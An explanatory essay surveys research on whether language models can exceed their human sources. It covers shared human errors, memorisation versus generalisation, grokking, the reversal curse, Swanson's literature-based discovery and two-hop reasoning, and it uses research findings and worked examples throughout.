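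Authors rarely state how competent they are, but their vocabulary, references and place of publication offer clues. An author's name may also be enough to estimate competence. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that estimates how reliable each person is using only their answers and a label for who wrote each one. The method treats each answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each person. This is a sensible way to find people who guess, but because the method assumes that errors are random, it may mistake people who all repeat the same myth for experts, who also agree with one another.

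### Errors that people share

Neither voting nor selection is reliable when the most common answer is wrong and the people giving it write the most. Cunningham notes that the most talkative people are sometimes the least accurate, for example on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 what people born under Virgo are like, it listed their traits as facts. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote 80 per cent of the text in the other's field, the model's score would fall from 74 per cent to 26 per cent, far below either person's.

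*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced questions designed to draw out common human misconceptions, and its examples show GPT-3, an early language model, repeating them. The paper argued that a better imitator of human text should repeat popular falsehoods more often, so making models larger wouldn't solve the problem on its own.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested scattered and shared errors separately by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then compared the probability that a model assigned to the correct solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong solutions that the error-generating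 program could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would assign 50 per cent to the correct solution.

A model with 86 million parameters, trained on solutions containing random errors, preferred the correct solution in 59 per cent of comparisons. When the errors followed a single false rule, it did so in 49 per cent, about what chance would give. When the models wrote out their own solutions, always taking the most probable token, those trained on random errors solved 53 per cent of the problems and those trained on a false rule solved 36 per cent. When errors were consistent, the models' preference depended on how often the false rule appeared in training. If it appeared in 80 per cent of the solutions, they preferred the false answer in 90 per cent of comparisons.

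A perfect imitator would score 50 per cent even with random errors, so the 59 per cent matters: training seems to favour a predictable answer slightly over unpredictable ones, before any change in temperature. Krestnikov found this effect only in models above a certain size. A false rule can also benefit from being predictable. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell to about 44 per cent when the models could learn which wrong answer would appear. In one exception, the truth did slightly better than a consistent false rule, and the study doesn't explain why. All these models were far smaller than those people use, and none had other subjects to check the false rule against.

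A large model also trains on other subjects, so a false claim about physics may conflict with engineering manuals and laboratory reports in the same training text, whereas Krestnikov's false rules conflicted only with the correct solutions. This may help large models reject some popular errors, but it can't help when the whole written record contains the same mistake or when no other text is relevant to the claim.

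Combining several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had different models judge 12 candidate answers to each problem, all written by one strong model. On one benchmark, their consensus picked a correct answer for 56.7 per cent of the problems, while a vote among the strong model's own answers picked one for 36.7 per cent. The consensus did better because the models made different mistakes, but the study also found that the mistakes they shared set a floor on the error rate. Models trained on much of the same text are likely to share quite a few mistakes.

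### Answers that nobody gave

A vote can only choose among the answers that sources give. If no source ever gives the right answer, a perfect imitator assigns it a probability of zero, and lowering the temperature leaves it at zero. A real model may give it some small probability, but lowering the temperature would make that smaller still. Zhang and colleagues say their results provide no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, though it does include combining facts known to different people.

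Cunningham's essay describes three ways an imitator might go further than the people it imitates. One is interpolation. Suppose two estate agents both know that a certain kind of house with a garden and a garage sells for £300,000. One also knows that it sells for £270,000 without the garden, and the other that it sells for £280,000 without the garage. Neither agent knows enough to price the house with no garden and no garage. A model trained on both agents' records can work out that it sells for £250,000, provided the two effects add up. That price appears nowhere in the training data, but the model needs the right idea of how the facts fit together to find it.

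A model might also learn a pattern that people had missed. In Cunningham's hypothetical, the training text includes many observations of Venus, but the astronomers who wrote it have a poor theory of how the planet moves. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as those astronomers would, using their theory. If it has to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict the observation itself, and may use the true pattern. The model could therefore have learned more about how Venus moves than its answer to a direct question shows.

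The remaining possibility is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. Many people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Cunningham cites a study in which a model trained on people's judgements of summaries wrote summaries that raters preferred to human ones 70 per cent of the time. He cautions that the human writers may have been aiming at something different. The result also depended on collecting new judgements, which goes beyond imitating existing text. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people by finding patterns they had missed.

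## How can memorised facts be told apart from patterns that transfer?

If a model correctly prices a house that no estate agent ever priced, it has probably used a pattern. If the house's price appeared in its training text, the model may have recalled the price or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training document that states the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that later prints those digits may have recalled or calculated them, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

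### Measuring memorisation

The most direct test is to give a model the start of a passage from its training text and see whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters, and used the first 50 tokens of each as the prompt. They calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 probabilities, so a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90 per cent would reproduce the passage only 0.5 per cent of the time. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

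Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. When researchers gave it only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy.

Short passages can pass a test like this because they are predictable. After "The murder was committed by", a model may well write "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, correct for this by comparing the probability of an ending after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. If the two are similar, the ending is common, and producing it is little evidence that the model memorised that particular document.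 In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that the older test would have labelled memorised were common in this way. A model may still have stored a common phrase, because the comparison tests only whether the model links the phrase to one opening.

Another measure asks whether a model would have predicted a passage equally well without training on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a document x as

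mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Researchers trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text. Each model trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 hadn't. Models that had trained on a news report about a suspended Texas student predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that hadn't. For an automated notice about stock options, the difference was only 4 points, because the collection contained many almost identical notices.

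By this measure, models have hardly memorised the most familiar facts. Removing one document that says Paris is the capital of France changes nothing, since thousands of others do too. Yet no model could work out the capital of France from general principles. Both measures work well for detecting whether a model has stored a particular text, but poorly for estimating how much of its knowledge consists of stored facts.

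### Why rare facts have to be stored

Memorisation causes problems for copyright and privacy, but a better learner doesn't necessarily memorise less. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that under some common conditions a learner can't be accurate without memorising.

Suppose someone learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photographs, and several species appear only once. One of those species may turn up again about once in every 10,000 photographs, while another may be so rare that it will never appear again. The learner can't tell which is which from a single photograph of each. Storing a species' label helps if the species reappears and does no harm if it doesn't, so the learner does best by storing all the labels.

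The benefit of memorising is large when many kinds of case are rare. Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner's. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner's error rate is about 15 per cent.

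Feldman's proof concerns labelling, but text is also full of rare cases. Nobody can derive the year a small-town library opened from other facts, so a model has to memorise it to state it reliably. By the same argument, if the only photograph of a species is mislabelled, a good learner will usually memorise the wrong label, and a model that learns the library's date from a single document that has it wrong will repeat the error.

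Stored facts can also help a model with new cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's work and argues that a model can combine rare cases it has memorised. For example, a model that had memorised one document about an unusual drug reaction and another about an unusual disease might have the information it needed for a patient with both.

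### More text than a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. They drew the 64 tokens in each sequence from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. They measured the amount a trained model had stored as the number of bits its predictions saved in compressing these sequences. As the training sets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

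At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, takes up about 60 terabytes, which is 133 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the shortage because text compresses well. Dividing a model's loss by 0.693 converts it to bits per token. OpenAI's loss of about 0.76 on computer code comes to 1.1 bits per token. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens would compress to about 2.1 terabytes. Prose is usually less predictable than code, and at 3 bits per token (a perplexity of 8), the total would be 5.6 terabytes.

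These smaller figures are the amount of data left over after a good model has used every pattern it has learned. To reproduce the whole training set, the model would have to store this remainder too. Its 450 gigabytes could hold between 8 and 22 per cent of the remainder, even if the patterns took up no space.

The capacity estimate is uncertain. Morris and colleagues note that an earlier study found about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small models trained on random labels. A lower capacity would make the shortage worse. The random-token experiments used models of at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion-parameter model extrapolates by a factor of 50,000. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and they may store a different number of bits per parameter.

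Limited capacity favours patterns because they are useful more often. Storing one sentence improves a model's predictions only when that sentence comes up, whereas using the same capacity to learn how English forms the past tense improves them in millions of documents. Training reduces the average loss, so it tends to keep whatever helps most often.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. With small training sets, the models memorised the passages. Once the training set held more information than a model could store, the model retained less about each passage and predicted unseen text better. With the largest sets, models completed passages from their training text word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so the remaining exact completions were due to the text being predictable.

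Repetition is a likely reason that a model with limited space can hold a whole Harry Potter novel. Training sets contain many copies of popular texts, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues note that near-duplicates made up most of the memorised content in earlier work. A passage that appears hundreds of times is worth storing because, like a grammatical rule, it helps the model predict text in many places. Cooper and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

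### Training as lossy compression

A lossy format such as MP3 saves space by permanently discarding detail that listeners won't miss. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin explains why discarding detail can also help with new cases. Exact copies of two recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common. A format that drops inaudible differences makes the two copies more alike, so what holds for one can carry over to the other.

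Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, tested whether pretraining does something similar. As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation Z. The researchers estimated how much Z reveals about the input X and about the text that follows, Y, and took the ratio:

optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

A ratio near 1 means that the model keeps little information about the input beyond what helps it predict. For instance, if two words are nearly always followed by the same continuation, an efficient model can represent them in nearly the same way.

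In OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers publish copies saved during training, both quantities rose at first. As the loss levelled off, the model began to discard information about the input, and the ratio moved towards 1. A version with 32 billion parameters followed the same course, but one with 1 billion did not go through the second phase. Across 47 models from six families, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The amount of information about the following text, taken alone, had almost no correlation with those scores (0.08).

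This is good evidence that larger models discard detail as they learn and moderate evidence that doing so makes them more capable. The correlation could partly reflect other differences between the models, and the estimates cover only stretches of up to four tokens. Researchers also have to examine the network itself to find out what a model has learned in place of the discarded detail, because the estimates don't show this.

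### A method found inside a network

The clearest example comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks of this kind and found that a network could go from chance to perfect accuracy on new cases long after it had learned all its training examples. They called this grokking.

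Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest, like a pupil who has memorised only part of a multiplication table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also correctly answered nearly all of the roughly 8,900 pairs it had not been trained on.

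The network had learned to add by rotation. It converts each number a into an angle, wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns. It represents this angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two numbers using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is one full turn of 113 plus 37. The angles for 150 and 37 are the same, so the network outputs 37 without a separate step to subtract 113.

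With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this near-tie by using five speeds at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, their cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for 38.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by altering the network. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent.

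They also found that the network switched methods gradually. It first memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in that last stage. Weight decay caused the switch. This training rule keeps shrinking every parameter, which favours solutions that work with small parameters. Without this or a similar rule, grokking did not occur. A shortage of space can't explain the switch, because the training answers amount to about 26,000 bits, and the network's more than 200,000 parameters could have stored them many times over at 3.6 bits each.

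Networks don't always learn this method. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) points to evidence that they can solve the same modular task by more than one mechanism, and that success on new cases depends on the share of possible cases they train on.

Large language models do something similar with ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines positions around circles with steady movement along a line. To add two numbers, the models combine the two numbers' helices into the helix for the answer. The researchers checked this by changing the models' internal values. Schoolbooks don't teach addition by trigonometry, so the models probably found a method that their sources didn't use for addition, although it produced no new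 results.

### Separating the two in a language model

Most abilities are harder to trace than addition, so Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a general difference between the parts of a model that store particular texts and the parts it uses widely. Using about 20 million tokens of text, they estimated how sharply the loss responds to small changes in different combinations of parameters. Changing combinations that the model uses for many texts consistently affects the average loss, while changing those that matter for only a few texts has little effect on it.

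They then removed the low-impact combinations from three layers of OLMo 2 7B and tested what it could still do:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model could barely recite passages any more but reasoned about as well as before. So at least in this model, logical reasoning doesn't depend on the parameters that store particular texts. Accuracy fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78 per cent for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

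The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and reached the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but added it up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that precise calculation may depend on specialised parameters that few other tasks use. The second explanation would fit the helix.

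### Which documents influence an answer

Researchers can also trace answers back to the training text. In principle, they could remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much compute. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining.

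Researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For every question, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's answer.

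For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents that ranked below the top 500.

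The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. On all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one with code or a formula for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many examples and were applying it to new numbers.

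If reasoning draws on many documents and recall on a few, influence should be more spread out for reasoning, but in the larger model it was slightly more concentrated. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in training before a model can store it, though they also think the difference might be noise. They also examined only a small sample of the training text, so the model might have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the overlap between questions supports their view. The study shows that models can learn procedures that transfer to new numbers within a familiar type of problem, but it did not test unfamiliar types.

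### Changing the wording or the numbers

Developers usually report a model's ability as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Many of these questions have leaked into training text, so a high score may partly reflect stored answers. One check is to change the questions. If a model can solve the sheep problem when one town has 20 sheep, it should also solve it when the town has 30. A model that had stored the answer would still give 260 instead of the new total, 390.

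If the score falls after such a change, something didn't transfer, but it may not be the method. The edited model in Merullo and colleagues' study would have failed the sheep problem because of one addition, even though its reasoning was intact. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and new wording can make a question ambiguous. Comparing the written solutions step by step is more informative than comparing the scores.

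A stable score can also mislead, because the model may have been trained on something very close to the reworded test. Ruis and colleagues cite work showing that reworded copies of benchmark questions in the training text can affect scores even when software that looks for matching phrases doesn't detect them. Questions written after the training text was collected are a safer test, and problems that nobody has solved are safer still.

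Substantial evidence nevertheless suggests that models rely on familiar material. According to Ruis and colleagues, several earlier studies found that models reason better on kinds of problem that are frequent in their training text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, describes models that solve individual mathematics problems but fail when a question combines them. But Ruis and colleagues only used types of problem on which their models got at least 80 of 100 questions right, a score that would be difficult to reach with stored answers alone. Models seem able to handle new numbers in common types of problem, but less dependably in rare or combined ones.

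### Facts stored in one direction

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they prompted a model with the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

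The cause appears to be word order. Training on that sentence teaches a model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to test whether models instead fail to understand that relations can be inverted. It found that models do understand this, and that training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. Models can also usually reverse a fact if the sentence is in the prompt.

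Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law. Writers mention famous facts in both orders, but most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

This failure to infer reversed facts persisted in 2026. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) describes training a model on 39,800 of 40,000 statements of artificial facts about 1,000 entities. The training data left out only the reversed versions of 200 facts, so it repeatedly showed that every relation works both ways. A model trained in the standard way still scored close to zero on the missing 200.

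Other training methods do better. One is masking, in which the model fills in hidden parts of a sentence, including its beginning. When Coda-Forno and colleagues added masking to ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing reversals rose to 99.5 per cent. A pretrained model reached 45 per cent on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 50 per cent by changing only its training data.

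Even these improvements may not mean better knowledge of the facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse. With masking added, the two were no more closely related than the representations of two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the reverse as a separate entry, though the researchers could not rule out a more complicated link.

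Reasoning before answering helps a model find facts it has stored but can't immediately recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimated what share of a set of facts several leading models had stored, and what share they could produce. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98 per cent, but could produce only 74 per cent when it answered immediately and 89 per cent when it reasoned first. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 93, 58 and 76 per cent. These totals cover recall in general, so they don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from reversed questions.

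Standard pretraining has therefore not closed the reversal gap, although better training data and reasoning can partly make up for it. The gap matters most for facts that only one person wrote down, since these are the most likely to appear in only one order.

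## Can a model connect facts that no one person knew together?

A medical idea can go unnoticed even when everything it depends on is in print. If one group of specialists reports that A affects B, and another reports that B matters in disease C, someone who read both could suggest treating C with A, but often no one has read both. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, named this situation "undiscovered public knowledge".

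His best-known example was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers contract, turning the fingers white and numb. One body of research reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and its platelets less likely to clump. Another reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood and sticky platelets. Neither cited the other. Swanson, who was not a physician, read both and suggested that fish oil might help. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reports that nobody had proposed this before.

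Swanson turned the approach into a method, which the review *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes. The searcher picks a disease C and a substance A, collects the titles of papers about each from MEDLINE, an index of medical research, and lists the terms that appear in both collections. If no paper already connects A with C, each shared term B is a possible link between them. Swanson found other neglected connections, including one between magnesium and migraine. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the fish oil discovery and developed computer searches to help people make similar discoveries.

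A link like this is a reason to run a trial, but it doesn't prove that the treatment works. For example, aspirin lowers fever, and malaria causes fever, but aspirin doesn't cure malaria.

Physicians at Albany Medical College soon ran a trial of fish oil. As *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports, they gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then exposed them to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, which occurs without an underlying illness. Among patients with this form, the physicians could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. The published p-value for that comparison is 0.05, but an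 exact test on the four counts suggests that chance alone would favour fish oil this strongly about 12 per cent of the time.

Swanson cited the trial as support for his method, but a later meta-analysis was less encouraging. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) included three trials of essential fatty acids, the nutrient group fish oil belongs to, and found no significant benefit from any of the supplements it covered. It called the literature inconclusive because most of the trials it reviewed were of poor quality. Swanson's connection was new and worth testing, but more than twenty years later nobody had established that it was right.

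### Why specialists leave gaps

The economist Benjamin Jones has an explanation for why nobody had read both sets of papers. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer or specialize, and the more they specialize, the more they depend on teams.

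Jones tested this on a large dataset on inventors. Over time, inventors made their first invention at a later age, became more specialised and were more likely to work in teams, according to the abstract that Klein reproduced in *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009). Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn, but the age at first invention hardly differed between fields. People in the most demanding fields therefore seem to cope mainly by learning a narrower part of their field.

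Teamwork only fills gaps in knowledge that somebody has noticed. A Raynaud's specialist who wonders about diet can call a nutrition researcher, but one who has never thought about diet has no reason to. A thousand specialties also make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to check by hand.

Training adjusts the same parameters on the papers of all thousand specialties, so a language model doesn't need to know which specialist to ask. But that doesn't guarantee it will connect the facts in those papers.

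### Hinton's argument from compression

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and helped develop the neural networks behind today's models, thinks training forces a model to link facts from different subjects because it has too little space to store each subject separately. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he estimated that GPT-4 holds thousands of times more knowledge than a person but has only about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain. To fit that knowledge into so few connections, he argues, a model has to store what different things have in common once, and then store how each one differs.

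Hinton's example was a question he had put to GPT-4 before it could search the web: why is a compost heap like an atom bomb? The model replied that the time and energy scales are very different, but that a compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more of them. Both are chain reactions. In their early stages, both roughly follow the equation

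dx/dt = kx

where x is the excess heat or the number of neutrons, and k sets how fast it grows. A model that stores this relationship once needs only a different k for each case. In a bomb, a generation of neutrons lasts about ten billionths of a second, while a compost heap takes days to warm up.

Hinton compared people with large models in a conversation with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. People have many connections but little experience, since they live for only about two billion seconds, while large models have few connections and a lot of experience. By his figures, a brain has 50,000 connections for each second of life. Microsoft's model trained on about 31 tokens for each parameter.

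The compost heap example shows that GPT-4 could explain a likeness between distant subjects, but not that the likeness was new. Hinton chose the pair, told the model in his question that the two were alike, and could recognize a good answer. Bartlett couldn't think of an answer, which shows only that the likeness isn't obvious. Runaway feedback is a standard idea in physics and engineering, and Hinton offered no evidence that GPT-4's training text lacked this comparison. Even if the comparison was missing, the model might have worked out the likeness when he asked, rather than during training as he believes.

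In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said that models would be doing the same for hundreds of things whose analogies people haven't seen yet, but he didn't name one. We would expect some of these analogies to lead to discoveries. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke takes up a question from Patel's podcast about why models that know so much had produced so few discoveries.

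Because a model has limited space, training favours patterns that recur across many subjects, such as exponential growth, but it favours connections between two small literatures much less. In 1985, training would have favoured a representation of thick blood that worked for both the fish oil papers and the Raynaud's papers. It would have done little to link fish oil to Raynaud's, because nobody had written about the two together and the link would hardly have improved the model's predictions.

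Hinton is less certain about the wider question than his example suggests. He told Bartlett that training on human data might somehow keep models from becoming much smarter than people.

### Questions whose halves different people knew

To test whether a model can connect facts, researchers ask it two-hop questions, which require joining two separately stated facts. Suppose one person knows only who wrote a film, and another knows only which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model trained on both people's writing might be able to.

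Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalisation*, and tested it using their network of about 25,000 people, places and other items, joined by about 54,500 invented facts. This time each artificial source covered a single area and contained only true statements, so the model had no errors to remove but had to combine facts from different sources.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included up to 80,000 two-hop facts whose halves belonged to the same source, so that the model could learn the form of the question. They then tested it on about 65,000 questions whose halves belonged to different sources. The model had to answer without writing down the middle step, such as the name of the film's writer.

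A model can answer some of these questions without connecting any facts. If a question asks for a country, the model can name the one that appears most often with that kind of fact. It can also name something that the training text links directly to the film, which would be right about 9 per cent of the time. Abreu and colleagues compared the model with a 20 per cent baseline for such shortcuts.

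| Method | Correct on questions no source could answer |
|---|---|
| Shortcut baseline | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Varied phrasing of the single facts | 37% |
| Model writes the middle step first | Over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts, so missing facts can't explain most of its failures. The shortcut could answer 20 questions in every hundred. If the model got all of those right, its score of 34 per cent means it also answered 14 of the other 80, or about one in six. This is evidence that it sometimes joined facts, but it usually failed to.

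Abreu and colleagues also explain why a model might learn to join facts at all. It could memorise the answer to every two-hop question in its training data, which would take one entry per question. Or it could keep one entry per single fact and look up two of them in turn. If D is the number of two-hop training facts, F the number of single facts and c the fixed cost of looking things up twice, the second method is at least as compact when

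D ≥ F + c

A learner that prefers compact solutions should then join facts, including facts that never appeared in the same source. With 80,000 two-hop facts and 54,500 single facts, the condition holds if c is no more than 25,500 entries. The model had to learn the single facts anyway, which should favour joining even more. Its low score therefore suggests either that real networks don't prefer compact solutions so strongly, or that two silent lookups take up a lot of their capacity.

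Accuracy on the questions that no source could answer rose steadily with the number of two-hop facts in training. But the supply of these examples is limited, because each has to come from a source that knows both halves. Suppose three facts lead to a certain writer and four lead on from that writer, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 two-hop facts. All 12 can appear in the training text if one person knows all seven facts, but none can if one person knows only the first three and another knows only the other four. So when knowledge is divided more sharply between people, there is more to gain from joining it, but a model has fewer examples to learn from.

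Adding reworded versions of the single-fact paragraphs raised accuracy from 34 to 37 per cent, perhaps because the model came to store each fact less rigidly. Rewording the two-hop examples had no effect.

### Writing down the middle step

The largest gain came from a short chain of thought. Asked which award a film's writer won, the model first wrote the writer's name and then the award. No source contained the answer to the whole question, but one identified the film's writer and another identified the award that person won. Abreu and colleagues point out that the chain of thought turns skill generalisation into skill selection, because the model only has to retrieve one fact after the other.

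Silent joining is plausibly harder because a network processes each token through its layers in a fixed order. To join two facts silently, it has to work out the writer's name in one layer and find the award in a later one. If the award is stored only in the earlier layers, the network has already passed them by the time it has the name. When the model writes the name down, the name becomes part of the input and goes through every layer from the beginning. Earlier research that Abreu and colleagues review fits this account, since larger models got better at recalling the first fact but not the second. They also cite a study in which the share of two-part questions that models got wrong, despite answering each part correctly, didn't shrink as the models grew.

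In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Unless they could write out their reasoning, the models completely failed to combine two facts that appeared only in separate documents. Even without writing it out, they could combine two facts that appeared in the same document or in the prompt, or an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining. Abreu and colleagues' model did somewhat better with separate facts, perhaps because it had been trained on many two-hop facts from the same network.

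Newer models can often combine well-known facts without writing out their reasoning, as Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He was 86, so the answer is radon. Probably few people have written those two facts down together. But each often appears on its own, unlike a finding from a single paper in a small field.

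Today's models can usually write out their reasoning, so whether they can connect facts without doing so may matter little when someone asks the right question. In Swanson's case, the difficulty was that nobody had asked the right question. A question about the award won by a film's writer makes it clear that the first step is to identify the writer. But a doctor who asks what might help with Raynaud's gives no hint that the answer lies in research on fish oil. The model has to choose among a great many possible links, most of which won't lead to a useful answer. Two-hop tests measure whether a model can connect facts when the question indicates the link, but not whether it can find the link itself.

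### A fact that no document states

Some knowledge is spread over many more than two documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer something that its training text only implied. They further trained a pretrained model on statements of the distances between various well-known cities and a city identified only by a code name.

One distance places a city somewhere on a circle. Two usually leave two possible places, and a third rules one out. A city about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid must be Paris or somewhere close to it. Someone with all three statements and a map could easily work this out. The model was trained on these statements separately, and the researchers neither showed them to it again nor let it write out its reasoning. It could still say that the city was Paris, and it used this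 to answer other questions about it.

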